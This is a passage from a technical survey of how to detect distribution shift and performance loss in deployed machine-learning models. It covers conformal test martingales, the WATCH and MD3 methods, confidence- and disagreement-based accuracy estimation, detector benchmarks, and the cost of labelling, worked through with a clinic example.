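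where λ sets how much weight the substitute gets. If 22% of 50 diagnosed patients were misclassified, and the second model puts the error rate at 18% for them and 20% for 1,000 others, the estimate with λ = 1 is 22 + (20 − 18) = 24%. A systematic bias in the second model cancels out as long as the diagnosed patients are a random sample of the batch. A poor substitute makes the estimate less precise.

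### Why repeated testing breaks ordinary p-values

When nothing has changed, a monitor that runs a test at the 5% level every hour produces 24 × 0.05 = 1.2 false alarms a day on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one in a day is

1 − 0.95²⁴ = 0.71

After a week, the probability of at least one false alarm is above 99.9%. The two-sample tests described earlier all have this problem. Adding new data to the old before each test doesn't help. The tests are then no longer independent, but someone who keeps testing will still eventually get a p-value below 0.05, even if nothing has changed.

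The Bonferroni correction works here too if the operator knows how many tests there will be, so it doesn't suit a monitor with no planned end. For one day of hourly tests, the significance level for each test would be 0.05/24, or about 0.002.

One alternative is to accept false alarms but limit how often they occur. The average run length is the expected time until the first alarm when nothing changes. If the monitor restarts after each alarm, it is also the average time between false alarms. For independent tests at level α, the average run length is 1/α tests, so the hourly monitor has an average run length of 20 hours. The clinic's rule from the first section raises an alarm when a window of 100 patients contains more than 20 errors. Its false alarm rate is 11% per window, so its average run length is about nine windows, or 900 patients.

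An operator who can tolerate an average of one false alarm every 30 days needs to run each hourly test at a significance level of 1/720, or about 0.0014. The chance of a false alarm on any given day is then 3.3%, compared with 71% at the 0.05 level. But about one monitor in ten will still raise its first false alarm within three days.

The observed time between false alarms is harder to compare between experiments because, as Cerqueira and colleagues point out, it depends on the length of the stream and the spacing of the drifts. They therefore report the number of false alarms per fixed number of cases instead.

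### Betting against "no change"

Another approach limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, no matter how long the monitor runs or how often someone checks it. It treats monitoring as a series of bets, in which a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that the data are changing. If they aren't, the bets are fair and the gambler can't expect to make a profit, so a large fortune is evidence of change.

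Conformal test martingales, which Vladimir Vovk and others have developed since 2003, turn this idea into a procedure. Their null hypothesis is that the data are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the cases is equally probable. Independent cases from one fixed distribution satisfy this. The procedure has three steps:

1. Give each case a score for how strange it is, such as the distance between the predicted and the correct value.
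2. Compare the new case's score with the n earlier ones to get a conformal p-value: p = (number of larger scores + u × number of equal scores)/(n + 1). The new score counts as equal to itself, and u is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties.
3. Bet on p and update the gambler's wealth.

If the new case is the fifth strangest of 100, p is between 0.04 and 0.05. If the data are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After a harmful change, new cases tend to be stranger than the old ones, so small p-values become more common.

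Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, use a simple bet that multiplies the gambler's wealth by

1 + b(p − 0.5)

where b is −1 for a bet on small p-values, 1 for a bet on large ones and 0 for no bet. With b = −1, a p-value of 0.1 multiplies the wealth by 1.4 and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. If all p-values are equally likely, the average factor is exactly 1. The wealth is then a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its current value. It may grow by luck, but it grows on average only if the data stop being exchangeable.

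The alarm threshold follows from Ville's inequality. If M_t is the wealth after t cases and M_0 the starting wealth, then for exchangeable data

P(M_t/M_0 ≥ c for some t) ≤ 1/c

A monitor that raises an alarm when wealth reaches 100 times its starting value therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, even if it checks after every case for years. Markov's inequality gives the same 1% limit only for a single time fixed in advance.

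But the gambler loses money while waiting for a change. Suppose that after a change, all p-values fall between 0 and 0.5. A gambler who starts with one unit when the change happens and always bets on small p-values typically reaches 100 units after about 21 cases. If the same gambler starts 100 stable cases earlier, typically only about 0.01 units are left when the change happens, and reaching 100 units then takes about 42 cases. Practical versions therefore divide the money among several strategies, including not betting, and move it between them as p-values arrive.

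If the operator only needs a long average run length, a different rule can detect changes faster. The Shiryaev-Roberts procedure in effect sends in a new gambler with one unit at every step and raises an alarm when their combined wealth reaches c:

Σ_i M_t/M_i ≥ c, summed over the starting times i before t

When nothing changes, each gambler's expected wealth stays at 1, so the expected total grows by one unit per case. The total therefore takes at least c cases on average to reach the threshold. A gambler who enters just before the change has not yet lost anything.

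Under these guarantees, an alarm is false only if the data are exchangeable, but an operator may also consider an alarm false when the change is routine or harmless. A clinic that sees more injuries at weekends doesn't have exchangeable data, so a correct alarm may reflect only the weekly pattern. A conformal martingale can also react to a harmless shift in the mix of patients.

### How WATCH adapts to a mild shift

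WATCH, the system that Prinster and colleagues built, tries to ignore covariate shifts that it can correct for. An ordinary conformal p-value counts all earlier cases equally. WATCH gives more weight to those that resemble the new data. The weight of an earlier case with input x is proportional to

w(x) = probability of x in the new data / probability of x in the reference data

Suppose the clinic's classifier gives patients with a rash a 60% probability of disease and all others 10%. A case's strangeness is the distance between this probability and the true label (1 for ill, 0 for well). In the clinic's covariate shift, the share of patients with a rash rises from 20% to 50%, so earlier patients with a rash get a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and earlier patients without one get 0.5/0.8 = 0.625.

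| Patient | Strangeness | Share of reference patients | Share after weighting | Share of new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rash, ill | 0.9 | 8% | 5% | 5% |
| Rash, well | 0.6 | 8% | 20% | 20% |
| Rash, ill | 0.4 | 12% | 30% | 30% |
| No rash, well | 0.1 | 72% | 45% | 45% |

Without weights, any patient with a rash ranks among the strangest 28%, so a martingale's wealth would grow when many such patients arrive. After weighting, the reference shares match the new ones exactly, so the p-values are uniform again and the wealth stops growing. If the diagnostic criteria changed instead, patients who have a rash but are well would rise from 8% to 14% of all patients. Weights based on the inputs can't correct this, so the wealth would grow.

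A real system doesn't know the two probabilities. WATCH estimates their ratio with a classifier that learns to tell old inputs from new ones, and updates it as data arrive. It also runs a second martingale on the inputs alone, which starts the adaptation when it detects a change. The combination suggests what has happened:

- If only the input monitor reacts, the covariate shift is mild enough for WATCH to adapt to.
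- If both react, the covariate shift is too severe to correct, for example because the new patients are much older than any in the reference data.
- If only the main monitor reacts, the relation between input and label has probably changed.

This diagnosis can fail when two things change at once. If new criteria and a new mix of patients arrive together, both monitors react, and WATCH attributes the change to the covariate shift. The false alarm guarantee also assumes that the estimated weights are correct, so an alarm may result only from a poor estimate.

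The underlying theorem also needed a correction. The first four versions of the paper omitted a condition that makes the weighted p-values independent, and the fifth gives a counterexample with three observations. Prinster and colleagues found the gap while reviewing the theory with Claude Opus 5, an AI model from Anthropic. The missing condition holds automatically for the covariate shifts that WATCH handles, so the correction doesn't affect the experiments.

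In one of those experiments, a neural network made predictions from a survey of medical spending, and conformal prediction turned each prediction into an interval meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. After 500 of 3,000 cases, Prinster and colleagues made a harmless change to the mix of people, and the intervals still contained at least 90% of the true values. Averaged over 200 runs, the ordinary martingale raised an alarm but WATCH did not, and WATCH's intervals became narrower and thus more informative.

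A test on CIFAR-10 photos had a similar result. When Prinster and colleagues slightly brightened just under half of the photos, the ordinary martingale raised an alarm and WATCH didn't. When they brightened 60% of the photos more strongly, WATCH reacted but didn't reach its alarm threshold. It raised an alarm when they brightened 70% as strongly as possible. These results come from curves averaged over only five runs.

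### Tracking a deployed model's risk

In 2021, Podkopaev and Ramdas proposed a more direct approach that tracks the deployed model's risk. Risk here means average loss, such as the error rate or the share of prediction intervals that miss the true value. The monitor raises an alarm when there is strong enough evidence that the risk has exceeded a tolerated level. A change that lowers the risk or doesn't affect it is not meant to trigger an alarm.

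GLIDE shows how betting makes this valid for continuous use. After t batches, the monitor computes the average risk so far, R̄_t, and subtracts a margin to get a lower bound L_t. The alarm rule is

L_t > τ

where τ is the worst average risk that the operator will tolerate. Ville's inequality sets the margin so that the chance of L_t ever exceeding the true average is at most δ, for instance 1%. The margin adapts to how much the results vary from batch to batch.

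Averaging over the whole history slows the response to change, as it does in DDM. Suppose the clinic tolerates a 20% error rate and has had 50 weeks at 16%. If the error rate then jumps to 25%, the average doesn't reach 20% for another 40 weeks, and the alarm takes even longer because of the margin. GLIDE recommends averaging over recent batches only. With a ten-week average, the average passes 20% in the fifth week after the jump.

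Prinster and colleagues compared WATCH with the methods of Podkopaev and Ramdas on three datasets with concept drift. The table shows the average number of cases between the change and the alarm. In the first two columns of results, both methods have at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. In the other three, the average run length is 20,000 cases.

| Dataset | WATCH, 1% limit | Risk tracking, 1% limit | WATCH, run length | Risk tracking, run length, every case | Risk tracking, run length, batches of 50 |
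|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 | 197 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 | 241 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 | 289 |

When the probability of ever raising a false alarm was limited, WATCH detected shifts three to five times faster than risk tracking. When a minimum average run length was required instead, WATCH had a much smaller lead over risk tracking run on every case, and no lead on the bicycle hire data. That version of risk tracking is slow to compute because the work grows with the square of the number of cases. Ordinary conformal martingales detected shifts as fast as WATCH on all three datasets, so WATCH's ability to adapt barely slowed its detection.

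The comparison favours WATCH in one respect, because it included only harmful changes and so did not penalise WATCH for also reacting to harmless ones. A change in P(Y|X) that made the labels easier to predict would produce unusually large p-values. The gambler also bets on those, so WATCH could raise an alarm. Risk tracking would not, which is what its users would want. Both methods need correct labels, so both are subject to the delays described above.

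### "The Window Dilemma"

Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) argue in *The Window Dilemma* that drift detection is an ill-posed problem, meaning one with no well-defined answer. Most detectors compare an older stretch of data with a newer one. Choosing stretches that accurately represent the old and new conditions requires knowing when and how the data changed, which is what the detector is supposed to find out. An alarm therefore shows that the two chosen stretches differ, but not that the process behind them has changed in the way the comparison suggests.

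In one example, a stream of numbers has a standard deviation of 1 and a mean that rises from 0 to 10 over 100 steps. If a detector cuts the stream in the middle, the two halves have means of about 2.5 and 7.5, so the change looks half as large as it was. If it cuts at step 90, the newer part has a mean of 9.5, close to the current value, but the older part has a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 2.8, which doesn't match the stream at any point in its history. A cut near the start has the reverse problem, with an older part close to the stream's starting value and a newer part that mixes data from most of the rise.

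Nobody can check a detector's alarms on a real stream, because there is no record of when drift occurred. Researchers therefore often judge a detector by whether retraining a classifier after its alarms makes the classifier more accurate. Gower-Winter and colleagues call this a fallacy, because retraining on recent data can help even without drift. They cite earlier comparisons in which detectors that raised more alarms tended to do better, up to a point.

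They then tested whether detectors help keep a classifier accurate by comparing 22 methods on 11 streams of 1,600 to 581,012 cases. The methods included simple classifiers that start afresh after an alarm or at fixed intervals, and random forests, which combine many decision trees. The table gives accuracy on four streams and the median rank over all 11. Naive Bayes is a simple classifier that treats the features as independent within each class.

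| Method | Electricity prices | Insects, abrupt change | Weather | Rialto | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, no resets | 76.3% | 53.6% | 69.6% | 18.8% | 17 |
| Naive Bayes, reset by DDM | 82.4% | 61.2% | 71.1% | 25.0% | 14 |
| Naive Bayes, reset by ADWIN | 82.3% | 63.2% | 70.7% | 30.3% | 16 |
| Naive Bayes, reset at fixed intervals | 86.3% | 54.2% | 73.2% | 34.9% | 12 |
| Random forest, trained once | 62.6% | 55.8% | 72.8% | 14.2% | 14 |
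| Random forest, retrained on recent data | 81.9% | 69.8% | 72.1% | 80.3% | 4 |
| Random forest, retrained on all data | 78.2% | 63.2% | 79.1% | 81.3% | 3 |
| Adaptive random forest with drift detectors | 88.3% | 71.4% | 78.1% | 72.8% | 2 |

The choice of classifier mattered more than the choice of detector. The adaptive forest performed best, but it could learn from each case immediately, while the ordinary forests had to wait for 50 to 5,000 cases between updates. When Gower-Winter and colleagues made the adaptive forest wait too, its accuracy on a forest-cover dataset fell from 89.4% to 69.7%. A regularly retrained forest then did best on every stream, but it was the one trained on all past data on eight streams and the one trained on recent data on the other three. A user would still need to know in advance which of the two to use.

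These experiments are good evidence for retraining regularly where labels are plentiful and retraining takes few resources. As Gower-Winter and colleagues acknowledge, a classifier's accuracy is poor evidence of whether an alarm was correct, so the experiments can't show that the detectors failed to find drifts. The detectors also ran with default settings, which often aren't the best. A hospital that has to validate every new version of a model can't retrain it every 50 patients, and an engineer who monitors a machine for faults may have no model to retrain.

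Drift detection is well-posed when the question specifies a time window and a threshold, so the claim that it is ill-posed is too broad. For example, a monitor can test whether the error rate over the past month was above 20%, with a known risk of error. Asking only whether the distribution has changed is vague, because a stream is always changing a little. Martingales also weaken the objection, since their false alarm guarantee doesn't depend on how the stream is divided into windows. But the choice of scores and bets determines which changes they detect quickly, and they too will raise alarms that mean little on data with weekly or seasonal patterns. An operator therefore has to decide which comparison matters before choosing a detector. Gower-Winter and colleagues want detectors to show where and how the data changed, because an alarm alone gives little idea of what to do next.

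### How stream detectors compare

Cerqueira and colleagues create drift artificially so that they know where it occurs. They shuffle a real dataset to remove any existing drift, insert one change at a random point in the second half, and repeat this 50 times for each dataset and type of change. The deadline for a correct alarm is 500 to 2,500 cases after the change ends, depending on the dataset.

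The table shows results, averaged over seven datasets, for six detectors that monitor a classifier's errors. The drift relabels one class as another. Recall is the share of drifts detected, and F1 combines it with precision. SEED compares parts of a window much as ADWIN does, STEPD compares recent accuracy with earlier accuracy, and GMA tracks a moving average of the errors.

| Detector | Recall, abrupt | F1, abrupt | Recall, gradual | Precision, gradual |
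|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| STEPD | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| ABCD | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| ADWIN | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| DDM | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.78 | 0.06 |
| GMA | 1.00 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.08 |

Even the two best detectors missed about four in ten drifts, and for gradual changes more than three quarters of their alarms were false. GMA caught every drift because it raised alarms almost constantly. DDM probably had high recall on gradual drifts for the same reason, since only 6% of its alarms were correct. Precision would be even lower in a stream with longer periods between drifts, just as it is lower when foreign inputs are rare.

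A detector's performance also depends on its settings. Cerqueira and colleagues tuned each detector on six of the datasets and tested it on the seventh. Tuning improved the typical F1 of most detectors, though not SEED's, and accounts for much of STEPD's success. Two older methods, EWMA and the Page-Hinkley test, still performed poorly after tuning.

The benchmark makes detection easier than in a typical deployment because every label arrives immediately and shuffling removes daily and seasonal patterns. It can also make detection harder, because the classifier keeps learning after each case and its errors may subside before a detector has gathered enough evidence. A fixed model's errors would continue, giving the detector more time. Neither this benchmark nor the experiments in *The Window Dilemma* included conformal martingales, so they don't show whether WATCH would do better than SEED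 or STEPD on the same streams.

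## Telling harmful shift from harmless shift without labels

DDM, ADWIN and WATCH all need correct labels. Without labels, a monitor needs additional assumptions about how the data change to detect whether a model now makes more errors.

### Why some losses leave no trace

The basic limit follows in four steps:

1. A label-free monitor decides whether to raise an alarm by looking at new inputs. Everything else it uses, such as the model and the reference data, stays the same.
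2. The model's predictions, confidence and embeddings depend only on the inputs, so monitoring them adds no information about the correct labels.
3. Suppose P(Y|X) changes and P(X) doesn't. A window of new inputs then has the same distribution as a window from before the change.
4. The monitor is therefore exactly as likely to raise an alarm after the change as before it, when every alarm was false.

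The clinic's new diagnostic criteria are such a change. They reduce the classifier's accuracy from 0.84 to 0.78, but 20% of patients still have a rash, and the classifier still predicts disease for them. A monitor with a 5% false alarm rate therefore still has a 5% chance of raising an alarm in each window, whether the window contains a hundred patients or a million. A more sensitive setting would increase the alarm rate equally before and after the change.

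Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this limit for their detector in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, and Greco and colleagues acknowledge it for DriftLens.

### What assumptions make accuracy computable

A monitor can detect a change in the inputs, but the change alone doesn't determine the model's new accuracy. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that accuracy is computable for every classifier only if the assumptions about the shift leave a single possible P(Y|X) for the new data. If two remain possible, some classifier is more accurate under one than under the other. A method that could estimate every classifier's accuracy could also identify the best classifier, so estimating accuracy is as hard as finding the best classifier.

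In the clinic example, the share of patients with a rash rose from 20% to 35%. Without any assumption about the shift, the classifier's accuracy could be anything from 0 to 1, because the new diagnoses could be anything. Assuming either covariate shift or label shift gives an exact figure. In the reference data, the classifier misdiagnoses the 8% of patients who have a rash but are well and the 8% who are ill without a rash. To find each group's new share, the clinic multiplies its old share by the new frequency of the group's input (under covariate shift) or label (under label shift) divided by the old frequency.

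| Assumption | Weight for well patients with a rash | Weight for ill patients without a rash | Estimated error | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 0.35/0.20 = 1.75 | 0.65/0.80 = 0.81 | 0.205 | 0.795 |
| Label shift | 0.50/0.80 = 0.625 | 0.50/0.20 = 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Unlabelled data can't distinguish the two shifts, so no single method can be right in both cases. The covariate-shift estimate also requires the reference data to include every kind of new input. For example, a hospital that starts to admit children can't represent them by reweighting its data on adult patients.

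### Concept drift is hard to detect even with labels

Labels remove the basic limit, but even with labels, no single detector works for every kind of concept drift. *On the Hardness and Necessity of Supervised Concept Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues) calls a detector universal if it raises correct alarms with high probability on any stream, given enough data. Universal detectors exist for changes in P(X) and in the joint distribution, but not for changes in P(Y|X) alone.

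Part of the difficulty is that a detector would have to compare the labels of identical inputs from different times. The clinic can do this because its only input is whether the patient has a rash. Two X-rays are almost never identical, so a detector for X-rays has to assume that similar images have similar labels.

Most detectors avoid the problem by monitoring the model's error rate, but the error rate can stay the same when P(Y|X) changes. Suppose the disease rate rises from 60% to 70% among the clinic's patients with a rash and from 10% to 12.5% among the others. The classifier's accuracy is then 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.84, the same as before. The error rate can also rise without concept drift, for example when more patients with a rash arrive. Hinder and colleagues prove that, for any family of classifiers of limited flexibility, there are data streams with such mismatches between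 error rate and concept drift.

They also measured how often this matters, using streams in which P(Y|X) changed once, at the same moment as the inputs. On electricity price data, DDM with a nearest-neighbour classifier detected this change 96% of the time, but it raised alarms in an average of 5.4 of the 7 stretches without change. ShapeDD, which monitors only the inputs, detected the change 72% of the time and raised alarms in an average of 0.2 of the 7 unchanged stretches. ShapeDD could detect the concept drift only because the inputs changed too, and it also reacted to about half of the changes that affected only the inputs.

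### Margin density

A change in the inputs is more likely to be harmful if it moves them to where the classifier is unsure. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2017) uses this idea in Margin Density Drift Detection (MD3). The margin is the region near the boundary between two classes, and the margin density is the share of inputs inside it.

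A linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary, already defines a margin. An input x is inside it if

|w · x + b| ≤ 1

where w and b are the learned weights and offset. For other classifiers, MD3 trains an ensemble in which each member uses a different random subset of the features. An input is inside the margin if the ensemble's probabilities for the two classes differ by at most 0.5, for example 0.7 and 0.3.

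MD3 updates the margin density after each input:

MD_t = λ · MD_{t−1} + (1 − λ) · S_t

where S_t is 1 if the input is inside the margin and 0 if not. The forgetting factor λ is (N − 1)/N, so with N = 500 the value reflects mainly the last several hundred inputs. When the margin density differs from its reference value by more than a set number of standard deviations (two in the experiments), MD3 asks for the labels of the next N cases. It retrains the classifier only if those labels confirm a loss of accuracy.

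The method works best when the classifier relies on several features that normally agree. A spam filter might use a message's wording and its sender's address. If spammers change their wording but not their addresses, the two features conflict and more messages fall inside the margin. If they change both, the filter may confidently accept the new spam.

Sethi and Kantardzic tested a support vector machine on artificial data with two features. The table compares the changes in error and margin density with the Hellinger distance, which measures how much the inputs changed on a scale from 0 to 1.

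| Change | Rise in error | Change in margin density | Hellinger distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature shifts | 0.19 | +0.43 | 0.33 |
| Inputs move away from the boundary | 0 | −0.04 | 0.58 |
| Inputs move towards the boundary | 0.05 | +0.42 | 0.58 |
| Both features shift drastically | 0.50 | −0.05 | 0.69 |

Margin density distinguishes the harmful move towards the boundary from the harmless move away from it, while the Hellinger distance is the same for both. In the last row, however, the classifier gets half of the cases wrong although margin density hardly changes. Sethi and Kantardzic consider such drastic shifts rare in practice, but they propose MD3 for security applications, where an attacker could cause one deliberately.

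A further test on six real datasets shuffled the values of either the most informative quarter of the features, which is a harmful change, or the least informative quarter, which is a harmless one. MD3 detected the harmful change in all six datasets and never reacted to the harmless one. A detector that used the Hellinger distance reacted to the harmless change in every dataset.

On four streams of spam, phishing and network attacks, MD3 with a support vector machine used labels for only 5% to 19% of the cases, and accuracy was on average 1.3 percentage points lower than with a monitor that had every label. But with a logistic regression designed to use as few features as possible, MD3 detected no drift in the phishing data, probably because too few features were left to conflict with one another.

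### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Margin density shows that something may be wrong but not how much accuracy the model has lost. Garg and colleagues estimate the accuracy itself with average thresholded confidence (ATC), which has two steps:

1. On labelled reference data that the model hasn't trained on, choose a confidence threshold t so that the share of inputs below t equals the model's error rate.
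2. On new data, use the share of inputs below t as the estimated error rate.

Suppose a model misclassifies 100 of 1,000 reference images, and its confidence is below 0.7 on exactly 100 of the 1,000. The threshold is then 0.7. If its confidence is below 0.7 on 250 of 1,000 new images, the estimated accuracy is 75%.

The images below the threshold need not be the misclassified ones. In the reference data, 40 correct predictions might fall below it and 40 wrong ones above it, and these cancel out. In general,

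true error − estimated error = P(wrong and above t) − P(correct and below t)

ATC therefore fails when the shift means that correct low-confidence predictions no longer balance wrong high-confidence ones. If 60 of the 250 low-confidence predictions on the new images are correct but 150 of the high-confidence ones are wrong, the model makes 190 + 150 = 340 errors, and its true accuracy is 66%. Such confident errors are common for objects from unfamiliar classes, such as the dogs labelled as trucks. If only P(Y|X) changes, the confidence scores don't change, and ATC's estimate stays at the old accuracy.

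Despite this, ATC worked well on many standard benchmarks. Its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods across image and text datasets, including some from WILDS. Some of those methods assume that a model's confidence matches its accuracy on the new data, which is often false after a shift. ATC requires only that its threshold remain valid on the new data. Garg and colleagues stress that ATC must still fail on some shifts, because their impossibility result applies to every method.

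### Models that agree on old data and disagree on new data

Disagreement methods test whether other models that fit the reference data equally well would make different predictions on the new data. They don't rely on the confidence of a single model.

Suppose a laboratory diagnoses a disease from the level of a protein in the blood. In the reference data, all healthy patients have levels of 3 or less and all ill patients have levels of 7 or more. The deployed classifier predicts disease above 5, but any cut-off between 3 and 7 would fit the data perfectly. If new patients have levels around 1, classifiers with any of these cut-offs agree that they are healthy. If the levels are around 4, a classifier with a cut-off of 3.5 disagrees with the deployed one about every patient, and we can't tell from the reference data which is right.

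Agreement is reassuring only if the correct rule is a simple cut-off and hasn't changed. Disagreement means the deployed classifier might be wrong, but it could still be right about every patient.

According to *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025), Detectron (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2023) fine-tunes further models to keep agreeing with the deployed model on the training data but disagree with it elsewhere. It then compares the disagreement on new inputs with the disagreement on normal ones. This requires keeping the training data and doing more training during deployment. A hospital may not be allowed to keep the data that long, and a small device may lack the computing power.

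### How D3M works

Nguyen and colleagues developed Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M) to avoid both requirements. It has three stages:

1. **Train.** Train a network whose last layer gives a probability distribution over the logits instead of one fixed set of logits. The deployed prediction ȳ is the class with the highest average probability.
2. **Calibrate.** Draw a sample of m inputs from held-out reference data. Draw K sets of logits for these inputs, divide them by a temperature and apply the softmax function. Then pick each label at random according to the resulting probabilities. For each of the K sets of labels, compute the share that differ from the deployed predictions, and record the largest share. Repeat this many times to learn which values are normal.
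3. **Deploy.** Compute the same number for a window of m new inputs. Raise an alarm if it is at or above the (1 − α) quantile of the recorded values, where α is the intended false alarm rate.

The number that D3M records in each round is

φ = max_k (1/m) Σ_i 1{ŷ_i^(k) ≠ ȳ_i}

where ŷ_i^(k) is the label of input i in set k, and the expression 1{…} equals 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they don't. If φ exceeds 12% in only a tenth of the calibration rounds, a window with 20% disagreement triggers an alarm at α = 0.10.

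D3M draws many sets of labels and relies on some of them differing strongly from the deployed model's predictions, rather than training a model to disagree. Because only the last layer varies, most draws would otherwise agree with those predictions, so Nguyen and colleagues added the temperature adjustment and the random choice of labels. If the class predicted by the deployed model has a probability of 0.9 after the temperature adjustment, a random label differs from it 10% of the time. In practice, D3M's result therefore depends largely on the model's average uncertainty, and D3M can miss confident errors for the same reason as ATC.

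### What the guarantees cover

The guarantees apply to an idealised D3M, which searches all models of a given type that have low error on the reference data and finds the one whose predictions differ most from the deployed model's. The proofs cover two-class problems and assume the correct labelling rule stays the same. They therefore exclude concept drift, and under the clinic's new criteria D3M would raise alarms only at its false alarm rate.

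If no suitable model disagrees more on the new data than on the reference data, the false alarm rate is at most slightly above α, and the excess shrinks exponentially as the training set grows. If the largest disagreement is greater on the new data than on the reference data, the idealised D3M detects the shift with high probability, given enough training data and new inputs. Detecting a difference half as large requires about four times as many new inputs.

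A harmful shift can also reduce the largest disagreement. Suppose model A disagrees with the deployed model on 2% of reference inputs and 8% of new ones, while model B disagrees on 10% of reference inputs and 3% of new ones. Model A's disagreement rises fourfold, which suggests a problem, but the largest disagreement falls from 10% to 8%. D3M is then hardly more likely to raise an alarm than if there were no shift, however many inputs it tests. Such a fall is less likely if the deployed model is accurate, because other accurate models can't differ much from it on the reference data.

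The guarantees also concern disagreement rather than error. In the protein example, patients with levels around 4 cause strong disagreement even if the deployed cut-off is exactly right. Nguyen and colleagues show that greater disagreement implies more errors if it rises by at least 2(κ + ε), where κ is an upper limit on the distance between the old and new input distributions and ε limits the models' error on the reference data. But the disagreement between two fixed models can't rise by more than that distance, so no actual shift can satisfy the condition. The low false alarm rate is therefore proved only for shifts that leave accurate models in agreement, not for every shift that leaves the error unchanged.

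### Results on benchmarks and hospital records

Nguyen and colleagues compared D3M with other detectors on three shifts known to reduce accuracy. The first used a heart-disease classifier trained on patients from Cleveland and Hungary and tested on patients from Switzerland and Long Beach. The second used CIFAR-10.1, which contains newly collected photos of CIFAR-10's classes, and the third used Camelyon17, the tumour dataset from WILDS. The table shows how often each method detected the shift from windows of 10 or 50 inputs, with α set to 0.10.

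| Method | Heart disease, 10 | Heart disease, 50 | CIFAR-10.1, 10 | CIFAR-10.1, 50 | Camelyon17, 10 | Camelyon17, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box shift detection | 13% | 46% | 7% | 12% | 16% | 87% |
| Old-or-new classifier | 15% | 98% | 3% | 4% | 11% | 59% |
| MMD with a learned kernel | 9% | 27% | 24% | 5% | 42% | 69% |
| Ensemble uncertainty | 13% | 64% | 33% | 68% | 14% | 82% |
| Detectron | 24% | 82% | 37% | 83% | 97% | 96% |
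| D3M | 38% | 69% | 40% | 74% | 89% | 99% |

The two disagreement methods did best on most tests, and by a wide margin on small windows of tumour images. Detectron was somewhat better overall, but D3M needs no training data after deployment. D3M's detection rate varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points over ten runs for windows of 50 heart patients. It detected the shift less often with 20 patients than with 10. D3M also depends on a well-chosen temperature, since a very high one makes it raise alarms all the time.

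Every shift in the table is harmful, so it can't show whether a method ignores harmless ones. Nguyen and colleagues tested for this using records from general internal medicine wards, where a model predicted which patients would die within 14 days. They trained the model on records from before 2018 and tested it on each later half-year. Its performance hardly fell, and D3M raised fewer alarms than the other detectors, which often flagged harmless changes.

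They then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups with a growing share of patients of other ages. Performance fell clearly, and all the detectors raised alarms. In these records, D3M's alarms therefore matched the loss of performance better than the other detectors' alarms did. But the harmful shift was artificial and strong enough for every method to detect. The records included no gradual loss of performance during normal use, which is the harder case.

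Live deployments could provide such cases if hospitals recorded both the alarms and the patients' outcomes. Dolin and colleagues cite a review which found that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. The sepsis program that issued more alerts early in the pandemic shows why outcomes are necessary. A monitor of its predictions could have detected the increase, but only the patients' actual diagnoses could show whether more patients had sepsis or the program was making more mistakes.

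### Labelling a small sample

Besides the test for a tolerated loss of performance described earlier, Dolin and colleagues propose testing whether performance has fallen below a fixed minimum, such as one set by a regulator.

Such a test needs more labels to detect a smaller loss. The clinic's new criteria raise the error rate from 16% to 22%. To detect this with 80% probability and a 5% false alarm rate, the clinic needs about 250 confirmed diagnoses from randomly chosen patients seen after the change. If it tolerates an error rate of up to 18%, it needs about 600, because the test must then distinguish 22% from 18% rather than from 16%. The clinic sees 50 patients a day and tests one in ten, so collecting these samples takes 50 and 120 days respectively, plus the wait for the last results.

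Sethi and Kantardzic illustrate the cost of labelling with a classifier that checks 500 million tweets a day for hate speech. Labelling 0.5% of them would cost $50,000 a day and take about 350 workers. However, the precision of an estimate depends on the number of labels, not on their share of the data. About 9,600 random labels, which would cost less than $200 at the same rate, are enough to estimate an error rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. Estimating how much hate speech the classifier misses would take a larger sample, because if one tweet in a thousand contains hate speech, 9,600 random tweets include only about ten examples.

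Medical labels are usually much harder to get, because they require an expert's time, another test or months of follow-up. Dolin and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce the number needed. One is to use substitutes, such as billing codes, or readmission within 30 days when the outcome of interest is readmission within 90 days. But the relation between the substitute and the true outcome can also change, such as when a hospital adopts new billing rules.

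The other is active labelling, which selects the most informative cases, often those where the model's predictions are least certain. If the clinic tested only patients with a rash, the new criteria would raise the error rate in its sample from 40% to 70%, and about 20 patients would be enough to detect the increase. But like the confirmatory tests described earlier, this sample would miss any change among patients without a rash. It would also greatly overstate the overall error rate unless the clinic corrected for how it chose the patients.

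The average error rate can also stay the same while a model becomes less accurate for one group. If the error rate falls from 20% to 10% for women and rises from 20% to 30% for men, the overall rate stays at 20% when the groups are the same size. Dolin and colleagues therefore propose a further test, which compares the joint distribution of patients' characteristics and prediction correctness before and after deployment. Detecting a drop in accuracy for a small group still requires enough labels from that group.

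Label-free monitors can help decide when to collect extra labels, as MD3 does. But a system that requests labels only after a monitor raises an alarm would detect the clinic's new criteria only by chance. To detect such a change reliably, the clinic has to keep testing some randomly chosen patients even when the inputs look normal.

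## Coupling-based monitoring: definition, measurement and evidence

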